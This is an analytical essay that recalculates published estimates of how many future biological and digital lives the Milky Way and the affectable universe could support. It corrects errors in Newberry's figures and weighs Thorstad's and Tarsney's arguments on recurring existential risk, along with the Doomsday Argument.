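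| | | 10^42 (Bradbury's figure) | 10^53 |
| | | 10^43 (10,000 erasures per operation) | 10^54 |
| | | 10^49 (a swarm almost as cold as space) | 10^60 |
| Energy per star | 4 × 10^44 joules | 9 × 10^43 joules (Ord's limit on starlight, for an average star) | 2 × 10^57 |
| | | 5 × 10^45 joules (the star's matter dropped into a black hole) | 10^59 |
| Operations per second per mind | 10^18 | 10^13 (a mind leaner than a brain) | 10^63 |
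| | | 10^15 (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 10^61 |
| | | 10^25 (an emulation that tracks the chemistry of cells) | 10^51 |
| Share of computing spent on minds | 100% | 0.001% to 10% (Shiller's range for 2050) | 10^53 to 10^57 |

The row for rival civilisations assumes that each expanding civilisation gets 10^5 to 3 × 10^7 galaxies, as Hanson and colleagues expect, with 50 billion stars per galaxy. Shiller's range is for 2050, so it is weak evidence about a civilisation billions of years old.

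Energy per star affects the total least, because its two alternatives differ by less than a factor of 100. The number of stars, the power of the computers and the needs of a mind can each change the total by a factor of ten billion or more. The lowest figure for computers is included only for scale, because it assumes no progress after TaihuLight.

Some of these inputs are connected. The row with 10,000 erasures per operation corrects a mismatch of units, so it should apply whenever a mind's needs are measured in arithmetic steps. Carlsmith's 10^15 is also a count of arithmetic steps. Combining it with the original 10^47 gives 10^61, but correcting the units reduces this to 10^57.

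Several inputs could also be wrong at once. If rivals leave us 5 × 10^15 stars, the computers are no better than Bradbury's, an emulation has to track the chemistry of cells, and a tenth of the computing goes to minds, the total is 5 × 10^40. That is lower than the published figure by a factor of 2 × 10^17, but still 5 × 10^29 times the number of humans born so far. With Ord's 10^21 stars and minds that need 10^15 operations per second, the total would be 10^62.

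Other authors have chosen different combinations of inputs. Arbital, for example, lists 4 × 10^20 stars and 10^42 operations per second per star. It estimates that a mind needs 10^16 operations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations per second per synapse. With Bostrom's 10^18 seconds and his rounding, these inputs give 4 × 10^55 lives. Arbital calls its figure for a mind "handwavy" and doubts that 100 operations per second could faithfully simulate a synapse.

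### Whether these are lower bounds

Bostrom presents 10^52 as a lower bound and 10^58 as the least that a mature civilisation could achieve. He treats both as minimums mainly because he doesn't count reversible computing, delaying computation until the universe cools, or energy from dark matter, all of which could raise the totals. According to the 2012 paper, using all the reachable mass and energy at the lowest possible temperature would allow 10^121 irreversible computations. Even at 3 × 10^26 operations per life, that would be about 10^94 lives.

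Bostrom gives 10^85 operations as a minimum, but a product is certain to be a lower bound only if every factor in it is at or below its true value, and several of his are close to the maximum. *Superintelligence* describes the number of stars within reach of the fast probes he assumes as close to an upper bound on what our descendants could acquire. His 10^47 operations per second for each star is the maximum for bit erasures at 300 K. All the starlight the affectable universe will ever produce could power at most about 3 × 10^85 bit erasures at that temperature, three times Bostrom's minimum. Calling his figure a minimum makes sense only if some of the technologies he left out would work on this scale, which nobody has shown.

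The 2012 estimate rests on better-supported assumptions about computers, but it leaves out travel time. In 5 billion years light can travel at most 5 billion light years, and a sphere of that radius takes up only 3% of the volume that Bostrom counted. If every star had exactly 5 billion years left, travellers moving at the speed of light would arrive in time to use less than 1% of the starlight in his calculation. This would reduce the estimate from 10^52 to about 10^50, unless the travellers could get energy from burnt-out stars. The 2014 estimate would fall by less because it is based on stars shining for 32 billion years, about as long as it would take to reach half of the galaxies.

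All three estimates also assume that no other civilisation settles the region first. In a footnote to the 2003 paper, Bostrom says he stopped at the supercluster partly because the larger the region, the less certain we can be that nobody else will have settled parts of it before we arrive. The later totals are less cautious. Bostrom and colleagues state that their figures assume there are no other intelligent civilisations in the observable universe. They also assume, "perhaps unrealistically", that we aren't living in a computer simulation that will end soon after superintelligent AI arrives.

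Bostrom calls the 2012 figure an "allegedly lower bound" and supposes that it has only a 1% chance of being correct. Even then, he writes, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His inputs give 10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20, which is 10^30 lives. He therefore understated the result by a factor of ten billion, and his comparison would still hold if the total were far smaller.

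The same paper has one estimate that needs neither space travel nor digital minds. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be 10^16 more lives. This is the closest to a real lower bound of any estimate in the three works. It requires only a habitable planet and a population an eighth of today's, though humanity would still have to survive for a billion years.

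## Newberry's estimate for the Milky Way, recalculated

The figure of 10^45 digital lives for the Milky Way comes from a technical report Newberry wrote in 2021 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He describes it as a working draft that probably contains errors. It has several, but most barely change the estimate. The exception is his assumption that the stars will keep shining at full strength for trillions of years. Correcting this makes the total a few hundred times smaller, unless the civilisation captures far more of the starlight than he assumes or finds other sources of energy.

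### Four regions, two kinds of people

Newberry considers four regions that humanity might fill: Earth, the Solar System, the Milky Way and the affectable universe. For each region he estimates how long the civilisation would last on average and how many people could live there per century, with separate estimates for biological and digital people. The table gives his figures as printed, to the nearest power of ten.

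| Region | Kind of people | Duration, centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Biological | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth | Digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | Biological | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System | Digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | Biological | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way | Digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe | Biological | 10^10 | 10^35 | 10^45 |
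| Affectable universe | Digital | 10^10 | 10^44 | 10^54 |

For humanity on Earth, Newberry assumes a duration of 10^4 centuries, or a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. He also tries 87,000 years, which gives 10^13 biological lives. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall inferred from humanity's survival so far that we should last at least that much longer if natural hazards were the only threat. Lasting 100 million years, roughly the longest estimate of the average gap between mass extinctions, would give 10^16 lives. Newberry considers a million years cautious because human-made dangers could shorten it by at most a million years, whereas good protection against disasters could add hundreds of millions. He keeps the population at 11 billion, the United Nations' projection for 2100.

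Newberry estimates how many biological people the Solar System could support by scaling up Earth's population in proportion to sunlight. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much power as Earth receives, so it could support about 2 × 10^19 people. They would live mainly in space habitats, which he thinks would take less energy to build than settlements on planets because builders would avoid planets' gravity and weather. Each person would have plenty of sunlight, about 16 megawatts, but building material would be scarcer. Mercury could supply only 15 tonnes per person for the habitat, soil and radiation shielding, so such a population would have to take apart larger planets as well.

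Digital people need much less sunlight. Newberry assumes that a digital person uses 20 watts, like a human brain, and that 1% of the available light goes to running digital people. Each digital person therefore needs 2,000 watts of sunlight, about 8,000 times less than a biological person gets in his estimate. Both kinds of person use 20 watts to think, but digital people don't need a biosphere, where sunlight falls on oceans, deserts and forests as well as crops.

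On Earth, 1% would be an enormous amount of electricity, about 1,730 terawatts. Roughly half the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere reaches the ground. If solar panels turned a fifth of that into electricity, they would have to cover a tenth of the planet's surface, an area equal to a third of its land. Around a star, 1% is easier to defend, because a Dyson swarm could supply it while letting nearly all the light pass.

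### The digital Milky Way, step by step

One per cent of the Sun's output is about 10^24 watts in Newberry's rounding, and dividing by 20 watts gives 5 × 10^22 people per star, which he rounds to 10^23. The total is then

10^23 people per star × 10^11 stars × 10^11 centuries = 10^45 lives.

With the Sun's output at 3.8 × 10^26 watts, the number of digital people per star is 1.9 × 10^23. Newberry's rounding makes his figure about half as large as it should be.

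The first two factors give a carrying capacity of 10^34 people at a time. This figure is sound as far as energy goes, even though it treats every star as being as bright as the Sun. Most stars are dimmer, but the galaxy probably has more than 10^11 of them, so the two errors roughly cancel. Ord puts the Milky Way's present output at 4 × 10^37 watts. One per cent of that would run 2 × 10^34 people at 20 watts each.

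Multiplying the carrying capacity by the duration assumes that the galaxy is full for nearly the whole period. That is reasonable if the period lasts trillions of years, since ships travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. Newberry leaves out the Andromeda galaxy, which he expects to collide with ours in about 4.5 billion years. Andromeda has around a trillion stars, and including them would multiply the number of stars by about ten.

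Newberry's range for the duration starts at 2.5 billion years, the average he expects for a civilisation that settles only the Solar System. It ends at 10 trillion years, when stars will almost have stopped forming. He treats every duration in between as equally likely, so the average is about 5 trillion years. He then halves this to 2.5 trillion years to allow for vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the lowest-energy state of empty space that would destroy everything in its path.

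This method favours long durations. If every number of years between 2.5 billion and 10 trillion is equally likely, the civilisation has a 90% chance of lasting more than a trillion years. Treating each tenfold range of durations as equally likely would be at least as natural. The average before allowing for vacuum collapse would then fall only about fourfold, to 1.2 trillion years, because the longest durations still account for most of it. The total therefore depends much more on how long the energy lasts than on which distribution is right.

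### The comparison with Bostrom, star by star

Bostrom's 2014 estimate has 10^29 digital people around each star, about 530,000 times as many as Newberry's. Bostrom uses all of the star's light and Newberry 1%, which accounts for a factor of 100. The remaining factor of 5,300 is the difference in power per mind, since Newberry allows 20 watts and Bostrom's inputs imply 3.8 milliwatts. (Rounding the Sun's output to 10^26 watts, as Newberry's figure of 10^24 does, would make the difference in power per mind look like 20,000.)

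The table compares the two estimates for a star like the Sun and adds Bostrom's 2012 inputs. Newberry's column uses the 10 trillion years in his printed table, and its number of lives is his printed total divided by 10^11 stars.

| | Bostrom, 2012 | Bostrom, 2014 | Newberry, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the star's output | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Power per mind | 38 watts | 3.8 milliwatts | 20 watts |
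| Minds at one time | 10^25 | 10^29 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| Duration | 5 billion years | 32 billion years | 10 trillion years |
| Energy used per star, joules | 6 × 10^43 | 4 × 10^44 | 1.2 × 10^45 |
| Digital lives over all time | 5 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^37 | 10^34 |

Newberry's estimate uses three times as much energy per star as Bostrom's 2014 estimate. It looks cautious because it uses only 1% of the light, but he assumes that the light lasts 300 times as long. He also gets about 20 times as many lives per star as Bostrom did in 2012, with only a fiftieth as many people alive at once. If the light lasted the 2.5 trillion years that he derives in the text, the energy would be 3 × 10^44 joules per star, still close to Bostrom's 2014 figure.

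Most of the disagreement over power per mind comes from Bostrom's mismatch of units. Counting roughly 10,000 erasures per arithmetic operation would raise his estimate from 3.8 milliwatts to 38 watts, almost twice Newberry's figure.

Newberry describes Bostrom's totals as extremely conservative. This is fair for biological people, since Bostrom's main estimate averages 100 million per star, while Newberry's method gives 2 × 10^19 around the Sun. The digital total is hardly cautious, because it already assumes that all of the starlight is used and that each operation takes the least energy the Landauer limit allows. Newberry calls it conservative because Bostrom counts only emulations of human minds, whereas engineers might design digital people that waste less energy.

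### Errors in the working draft

The corrections in this part are independent recalculations, not Newberry's own.

The smallest error concerns a brain's power use. The text gives 20 watts, but a footnote on Earth's digital population divides 1% of 170,000 terawatts by 12 watts to get 140 trillion people. Dividing by 20 gives 85 trillion, and both figures round to 10^14. The same passage gives Earth's total sunlight as 1,730 terawatts and then takes 1% of it, but the footnote shows that 1,730 terawatts is already the 1%. Following the text literally gives fewer than a trillion people.

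A larger error affects the biological population of the Milky Way. Newberry says that he multiplies the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars, which gives

2 × 10^19 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^30 people.

Newberry gives the Milky Way's biological capacity as 10^25, which is 200,000 times too low. The error carries over to his biological estimate for the affectable universe, because he gets it by multiplying the Milky Way's capacity by the number of galaxies. It doesn't affect the digital rows of his table, which he calculates from power instead.

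The error shows up in the ratio of digital to biological people. Both populations grow in proportion to starlight, so the ratio should be the same in every region, but it is about 10^4 on Earth and in the Solar System and 10^9 in the Milky Way and the affectable universe. Correcting the biological capacity brings the Milky Way's ratio to roughly 10^4 as well.

This matters to anyone who uses the calculator that accompanies the report. The calculator doesn't use the digital rows. It starts from biological lives, asks what share of resources will go to digital people, and multiplies by a number for how much more efficiently they use resources. In a worked example, Newberry sets this number to 10^9, although his imaginary reader gives no chance to settling anything beyond the Solar System, where his own table implies 10^4. The digital part of the answer is therefore 100,000 times too large.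 (It hardly matters in the example, because the reader also expects only a trillionth of resources to go to digital people.)

Newberry also mentions a much larger ratio of 10^23 digital lives for each biological life, which comes from dividing Bostrom's 10^58 digital lives by his 10^35 biological ones. Newberry rightly warns against treating this as a general rule, because Bostrom's biological people live only on planets around a tenth of the stars and leave most of the starlight unused, while his digital people use all of it.

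Newberry gives three different durations for the Milky Way civilisation. In the text, he derives an average of 2.5 trillion years, or 2.5 × 10^10 centuries. His table lists 10^11 centuries, or 10 trillion years, which is the longest duration he considers. Later, he says the duration for the affectable universe is the same as for the Milky Way but gives it as 50 trillion years, which can't be the average of durations no longer than 10 trillion years. The table lists 10^10 centuries, or one trillion years, for the affectable universe.

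Newberry also uses 4 billion reachable galaxies in the biological estimate and 8 billion in the digital one, although his assumptions should give 10 billion in both. These differences mostly disappear when he rounds to a power of ten.

The most important problem is that the stars can't supply enough energy. Running 1% of the Sun's output for 2.5 trillion years, across 10^11 stars, takes

3.8 × 10^24 watts × 10^11 × 7.9 × 10^19 seconds = 3 × 10^55 joules.

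Ord's limit on starlight is 0.1% of the stars' mass, so a galaxy with that many stars will emit at most about 10^55 joules over its whole life. Newberry's civilisation is supposed to capture 1% of this light, but it would use three times the total, or 12 times with the table's 10 trillion years. Newberry cites Ord's 0.1% to suggest that a civilisation could find far more energy elsewhere, but he doesn't check his own total against it.

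A century of life at 20 watts takes 6.3 × 10^10 joules. If the civilisation caught all the starlight the Milky Way will ever emit, it could support between 2 × 10^44 and 6 × 10^44 lives, depending on whether the galaxy has 100 billion stars or 400 billion. If it caught 1%, as Newberry intended, it could support a hundredth as many. The civilisation could still last for trillions of years, but its population would have to shrink as the bright stars died.

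The next table shows how each change on its own would affect the digital total.

| Change to the printed estimate | Digital lives in the Milky Way |
|---|---|
| None | 10^45 |
| 12 watts per person | 1.7 × 10^45 |
| Correct biological capacity | 10^45 |
| 50 trillion years | 5 × 10^45 |
| 2.5 trillion years | 2.5 × 10^44 |
| All the starlight the galaxy will emit | 2–6 × 10^44 |
| 1% of that starlight | 2–6 × 10^42 |

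The last row follows Newberry's assumptions most closely, so 10^42 to 10^43 is a better figure for what he set out to estimate. It is still more than 10^31 times the number of humans born so far.

Other energy sources could restore the original figure. A civilisation would need 6 × 10^55 joules for 10^45 lives, which is about 0.7% of the mass-energy of 10^11 average stars. Dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7% of its mass-energy, so an eighth of the stars' mass would be enough. Newberry mentions black holes as a possible source, but relying on them assumes much more ambitious engineering than a swarm that catches 1% of the light, so the estimate could no longer be called cautious.

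The same test applies to his digital total of 10^54 lives for the affectable universe. At 20 watts each, those lives would use about 6 × 10^64 joules, or 60% of all the starlight that region will ever produce. Using 1% of that starlight would support about 2 × 10^52 lives.

### How Greaves and MacAskill use the figures

In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill reprint six of Newberry's rows, from Earth to the Milky Way. They use the rows to indicate how large the future might be, without claiming to cover every possibility. Their table repeats the mistaken 10^25 for the Milky Way's biological capacity and the total of 10^36 that follows from it.

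Greaves and MacAskill use that total to show how much a small chance of a huge future adds to the expected number of people. They write that a 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way would alone add at least 10^32 lives. The claim holds despite Newberry's errors. Correcting the capacity would raise the total for biological people, while the limit on starlight would lower it. At 16 megawatts per person, a century of biological life takes 5 × 10^16 joules of sunlight, so all the Milky Way's starlight could support between 2 × 10^38 and 8 × 10^38 such lives. A 0.01% chance of the lower figure adds 2 × 10^34 lives, which is still more than Greaves and MacAskill claim.

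They then argue from much smaller numbers, because they don't want their case to depend on tiny chances of speculative futures. Their low estimate of 10^18 future people corresponds to a one in a billion chance of Newberry's biological Solar System scenario, with no chance of anything larger. Their restricted estimate of 10^14 is his figure for a biological population that stays on Earth for a million years. They call their main estimate, 10^24, a minimum for any reasonable view, but don't derive it from a particular row.

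If a digital Milky Way could hold 10^45 lives, it would contribute 10^24 expected lives even at a probability of only 10^-21. With the lower total of 2 × 10^42, the same contribution would require a probability of 5 × 10^-19, which makes no practical difference. Someone who rejects digital people entirely could still reach 10^24 expected lives by giving the biological Solar System a one in a thousand chance.

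An expected total of 10^24 lives is harder to reach if people can live only on planets. Greaves and MacAskill say that the Milky Way has well over 250 million rocky planets at the right distance from their stars for liquid water. If 250 million planets each supported 10 billion people for a billion years, they would hold 2.5 × 10^25 lives. Reaching the expected total would then require a 4% chance of settling all these planets, which many people would find too high. So the main estimate requires some confidence in digital people, in enormous space habitats or in settling planets throughout the galaxy.

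In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, a shorter statement of the argument, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) reach the restricted estimate of 10^14 without relying on Newberry. They suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years with 10 billion people per century. They mention that the Milky Way has around 250 billion stars and that settling even a few of them would greatly increase the number, but they give no total for space and no figure for digital people. The agreement with Newberry is weaker support than it looks, because their 10^14 mostly represents a small chance of a very long future, whereas Newberry's represents an average lifespan of a million years.

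"The Case for Strong Longtermism" later became a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), an open-access book from Oxford University Press. The table with the 10^25 figure is from the 2021 working paper, so anyone citing the chapter should take the numbers from the chapter.

Critics of longtermism also cite the 10^45 figure. The essay *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* opens by asking readers to imagine 10^45 digital people living in computer simulations throughout the Milky Way. Newberry's figure counts everyone who would live over 10 trillion years, though the essay's wording suggests a population that exists all at once.

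## From the number that could exist to the number to expect

A galaxy with enough energy for 10^42 digital lives may end up holding none. To turn a capacity into an expected number, an estimator has to multiply it by the chance that humanity survives and settles the region, the chance that digital people are possible, and the share of resources that settlers would spend on running them. Each of these has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose the Milky Way's starlight could run 2 × 10^44 lives at 20 watts each. Humanity has a 10% chance of settling the galaxy, digital people have a 50% chance of being possible if it does, and settlers would then spend 0.1% of the light on them. The expected number is

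2 × 10^44 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 10^40.

Errors in these guesses usually matter less than the decision to include a larger region at all, as another invented example shows.

| Future | Probability | Lives | Contribution to the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth | nearly 1 | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Biological people fill the Solar System | 1 in 1,000 | 10^27 | 10^24 |
| Digital people fill the Milky Way | 1 in a billion | 10^42 | 10^33 |

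The least likely future supplies all but a billionth of the total. If its probability were a million times lower, it would still contribute a thousand times as much as the Solar System. Nobody has evidence that could tell a chance of 10^-9 from one of 10^-15, so the expected number is uncertain by at least that factor. (Whether such small probabilities should guide anyone's choices is a separate question.)

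### Newberry's expected total

Newberry lets readers enter their own probabilities for his four regions. If a region would hold L biological lives, a share s of resources goes to digital people, and they use resources e times as efficiently, his model gives

L × (1 − s + s × e) lives.

He assumes that the chance of creating digital people doesn't depend on how far humanity spreads, and calls this cautious because digital people would find space travel easier. The assumption can lower the estimate. If settling the galaxy and creating digital people each have a 10% chance, independence gives a 1% chance of both, but the chance could be as high as 10% if only digital people could make the journey. He relies partly on a survey to argue that digital people are possible. Only 16.5% of the machine-learning experts in it doubted that human-level AI would ever arrive. He grants that such an AI need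 not be a person, so the survey is weak evidence for digital people.

His headline result is about 10^30 expected lives, but he doesn't list the probabilities behind it. This figure is much lower than his own arguments support. He thinks it would be overconfident to say that humanity will never leave the Solar System, and his table gives 10^36 biological lives for the Milky Way. A one in a million chance of that future would by itself contribute 10^30 expected lives, and a 1% chance would contribute 10^34.

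Newberry's worked example is for "an extremely conservative reader", who gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going farther. With s at 10^-12 and e at 10^9, the Solar System's contribution should be

10^-4 × 10^27 × (1 + 10^-12 × 10^9) ≈ 10^23 lives.

Earth adds only 10^14. Newberry prints 10^28, which is 100,000 times too high. It is also ten times the number of lives his table would give for the Solar System if biological people were certain to settle it. Elsewhere he calculates that a one in a million chance of settling the Solar System gives 10^21 expected lives, which agrees with the simple multiplication. A resource share of 1 in 10,000 would produce 10^28, so he may have run the model with a different setting from the one he printed.

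The corrected figure is still a billion times the 10^14 lives he expects on Earth. Digital people add only a thousandth to it. For the sceptical reader, the expected number of future lives is huge because of a small chance of space habitats.

### Risk that returns every century

Newberry quotes Toby Ord's estimates of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the next century and about 1 in 2 over the long term. If humanity faced a 50% risk once and was then safe, the expected number of lives would only halve. A risk that returns every century lowers the expected number far more, because the chance of surviving t centuries at a risk of r per century is (1 − r)^t. At 1% per century, that chance is 37% after 10,000 years and about 0.004% after 100,000.

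Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates like Newberry's ignore this. With a constant risk, the expected number of future centuries is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r,

or 4 centuries at 20%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. Multiplying by the carrying capacity gives the expected number of lives. Newberry's 10^36 biological lives in the Milky Way fall to 4 × 10^25 at a risk of 20% per century and 10^28 at 0.1%. Thorstad generously assumes that the galaxy is full from the first century, although filling it would take millions of years.

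He also objects that Nick Bostrom's way of describing small reductions in risk makes them sound like modest achievements. On Bostrom's assumption that Earth could hold another 10^16 lives over a billion years, reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves an expected 10^8 lives. But for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting those ten million centuries, a constant risk would have to be no higher than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6), about 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. Thorstad adds that people today can do something about the risk in nearby centuries but very little about the risk a million years from now.

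In *High risk, low reward*, he asks how much a one-time reduction in risk would be worth. Suppose every century of human existence has the same value v, and some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century goes up by f × r. A civilisation that survives can expect 1/r centuries, counting this one, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v.

On this model, eliminating all of this century's risk is worth one extra century, whatever the level of risk and however long the Sun or the stars last. When risk is higher, there is more to remove but less future to save.

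The result changes if later centuries are worth more. Settlers spreading at a steady speed occupy a volume that grows with the cube of time, and if value grows in the same way, the gain from cutting this century's risk becomes f × v × (r² − 6r + 6)/r³. A 10% cut is then worth 60 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and 75 billion times as much if it is 0.02%. Thorstad doubts that anyone would expand so relentlessly. Even on this model, people who think extinction is likely should value cutting one century's risk much less than people who think it is unlikely.

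### Tarsney's expanding civilisation

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, combines recurring risk with gradual settlement. He compares two ways to spend a million dollars. A public-health programme would give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The alternative would slightly raise the chance p that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years, after which it would expand in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The value of the second option is

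p × ∫ (v_e + v_s × n(st)) × e^(−rt) dt,

where v_e is the yearly value of life on Earth, v_s is that of a settled star, and n(st) is the number of stars that settlers moving at speed s have reached by time t. Here r is the yearly chance of an event that cancels the benefit. That could be a later extinction. If humanity has already died out, it could be the arrival of another civilisation that fills the region instead.

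Tarsney assumes 6 billion healthy life-years per year for Earth and 300 million for each settled star. Reducing extinction risk then does more good than the health programme if r is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. This threshold implies a p of only about 2 × 10^-14.

Thorstad replies that settlers would have little reason to leave a new planet until they had filled it, which would take perhaps a thousand years. With stars about five light years apart, this slows expansion to 0.5% of the speed of light, so settlers reach 8,000 times fewer stars by any given date. The risk threshold falls only about ninefold, to 0.0000145 per year. While the galaxy is still filling up, the value of the stars is proportional to s³/r⁴, where s is the speed of expansion and r is the annual risk, so a fairly small drop in risk makes up for a large drop in speed.

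Thorstad leaves digital people out of his population figures because it is unclear whether they are possible, how likely or valuable they would be, and how their numbers would change over time. Newberry's capacity estimate makes it possible to add them. The table assumes that settlement starts now and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, that each star supports 10^23 digital people on 1% of its light, and that the galaxy's stars are evenly distributed throughout a sphere with a radius of 130,000 light years, as in Tarsney's model.

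| Constant risk per century | Average number of centuries survived | Expected digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 1% | 99 | 6 × 10^30 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 6 × 10^34 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 10^38 |

A steady risk of 1% per century therefore cuts the 10^42 lives that the Milky Way could hold by a factor of more than 100 billion. The remaining total is still a million times Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24. Starting a thousand years later would reduce the total by nine-tenths if the risk were 20% per century, but by only a tenth if it were 1%. Thorstad's argument greatly reduces the largest totals, but it makes the expected number small only if digital people are impossible or hardly anyone runs them.

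Uncertainty about the risk pushes the expected number up again, because the number has to be averaged over the possible risks rather than calculated from the average risk. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that risk will stay at 1% per century but allows a 0.1% chance that it will be 0.01%. The unlikely case contributes about 10^35 lives, more than 10,000 times as many as the likely one.

Tarsney uses the same kind of averaging in his case with Dyson spheres. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he gives an expanding civilisation a probability of at least one in a thousand. If there is one, he gives a probability of one in a thousand to a risk no higher than 0.000001 per year, and one in a million to Dyson spheres that support 10^25 lives at a time around an average star. Around a star like the Sun, that would take all of the star's light at 38 watts per person, which matches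 Bostrom's 2003 inputs. With all three conditions, reducing extinction risk is worth over a hundred billion times as much as the health programme, according to *Paper summary*, a version of the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum. The combined probability is one in a trillion, so Tarsney concludes that longtermism may depend on a willingness to act on tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

He also considers a less exotic model in which civilisation stops growing. If that civilisation supports a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, and the million dollars reduces near-term extinction risk by one in ten billion, the longtermist option does better whenever r is below about 0.006 per year. That is a risk of 45% per century, higher than most of the estimates Newberry quotes. The result depends heavily on how much the money reduces extinction risk, and here he assumes a reduction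 about 5,000 times as large as in the expanding case.

### Whether settlement would bring safety

Constant risk is a strong assumption. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, points out that if only a few causes account for most of the danger, a civilisation that has survived a thousand centuries has probably dealt with them. Space settlement could also create what he calls risk-independent islands. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all ten would be 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Only disasters that could strike everywhere would still threaten the whole civilisation. Large populations would then tend to coincide with low risk, so multiplying an average population by an average chance of survival would give too low a total.

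*High risk, low reward* accepts that settlement would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, and the risk from all sources at 1 in 6. He attributes much of the rest to engineered pandemics and AI systems with the wrong goals, either of which might reach a colony on Mars. Settlements many light years apart would have years of warning, but they won't exist for thousands of years. Some authors expect settlement to increase risk by causing wars.

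Sittler also considers the possibility that risk never falls. If inventions are like balls drawn from a bottomless urn, a civilisation may always be at risk of drawing one that destroys it. Even a limited supply of inventions could be dangerous. If a civilisation needs 500 inventions to reach the end of technology, and each carries a 1% chance of extinction, its chance of surviving them all is 0.99^500, or less than 1%.

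The outlook is more hopeful in an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources well spends a growing share of them on safety. Under some conditions, this drives risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that technology, not consumption, causes most of the danger, and that real societies underspend on safety because each country would rather let others pay. He sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage the risks.

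In his models, a long dangerous period removes most of the value of cutting risk now. With a 20% risk per century until safety arrives and 0.01% afterwards, a 10% cut this century is worth 160 extra centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if it lasts 50. But those figures assume that a safe century is worth no more than the present one. If safety led to a galaxy with 10^42 digital lives, even the 1.4 × 10^-5 chance of surviving 50 centuries at 20% risk per century would contribute about 10^37 expected lives. The dangerous period would have to last about 29,000 years to bring that contribution down to the 10^14 lives that Newberry expects for Earth. An estimate of the total therefore depends much more on whether risk ever becomes very low than on how soon it does.

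### What people would use the stars for

Most large totals depend on the assumption that a civilisation able to run digital people would run as many as it could. Thorstad argues that biological populations no longer behave this way. Modern societies could support many more children than they have, but fertility has fallen. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which world fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. At that rate, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born.

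Digital populations could escape this trend, since copying a person takes no pregnancy or childcare. A small group that liked making copies could also grow to outnumber everyone else. Thorstad considers a similar argument about religious groups with many children and replies that children often don't share their parents' wish for large families. The reply is weaker for digital people, because an exact copy would start out with the same wishes. However, whoever controlled the hardware could forbid copying.

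Owners of a star's output might also run computers that simulate no minds, store the energy, keep most of it for biological people, or leave the star alone. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom considers only one use, simulating a civilisation's own ancestors. In *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020) suggest that a civilisation might lose interest in creating simulated worlds or consider it unethical to deceive conscious beings about where they live. They add that even if creating such worlds were taboo, occasional violations could still produce a large simulated population.

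There is very little evidence about what share of starlight would go to running digital people. The expected number of lives depends on the average share, not the most likely one. If there is a 99% chance that nobody runs digital people and a 1% chance that they get a tenth of the starlight, the average share is 0.1%, even though the most likely share is zero. A trillionth of the Milky Way's starlight would still be enough for at least 10^32 lives.

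### The Doomsday Argument

The physicist Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument gives a different reason to doubt large totals. If our place in the birth order of everyone who will ever live is random, there is a 90% chance that we are not in the first tenth. More generally, the chance that the total will be more than k times the number born so far is 1/k. With 100 billion births so far, this gives a 95% chance that the total will be under 2 trillion and a 10^-31 chance that it will reach 10^42.

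Newberry gives three replies. One is that the argument actually predicts an infinite expected population, because the chance of a larger total falls too slowly for the average to settle down. That is true only if there is no upper limit. If the Milky Way can hold at most 10^42 lives, the average is

10^11 × (1 + ln(10^42/10^11)) ≈ 7 × 10^12,

or about 7 trillion people. Raising the limit to Bostrom's 10^58 brings this only to 11 trillion. This reply therefore gives no support to a finite estimate of 10^30.

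Newberry also says that the argument only supplies a starting point, which other evidence can change. But someone can apply it after considering all the evidence about rockets and stars, by multiplying their probability for each possible total N by 1/N, the chance of having our particular place among N people. This makes a galaxy of 10^42 lives 10^28 times less likely relative to a future of 10^14, however strong the case for it looked before.

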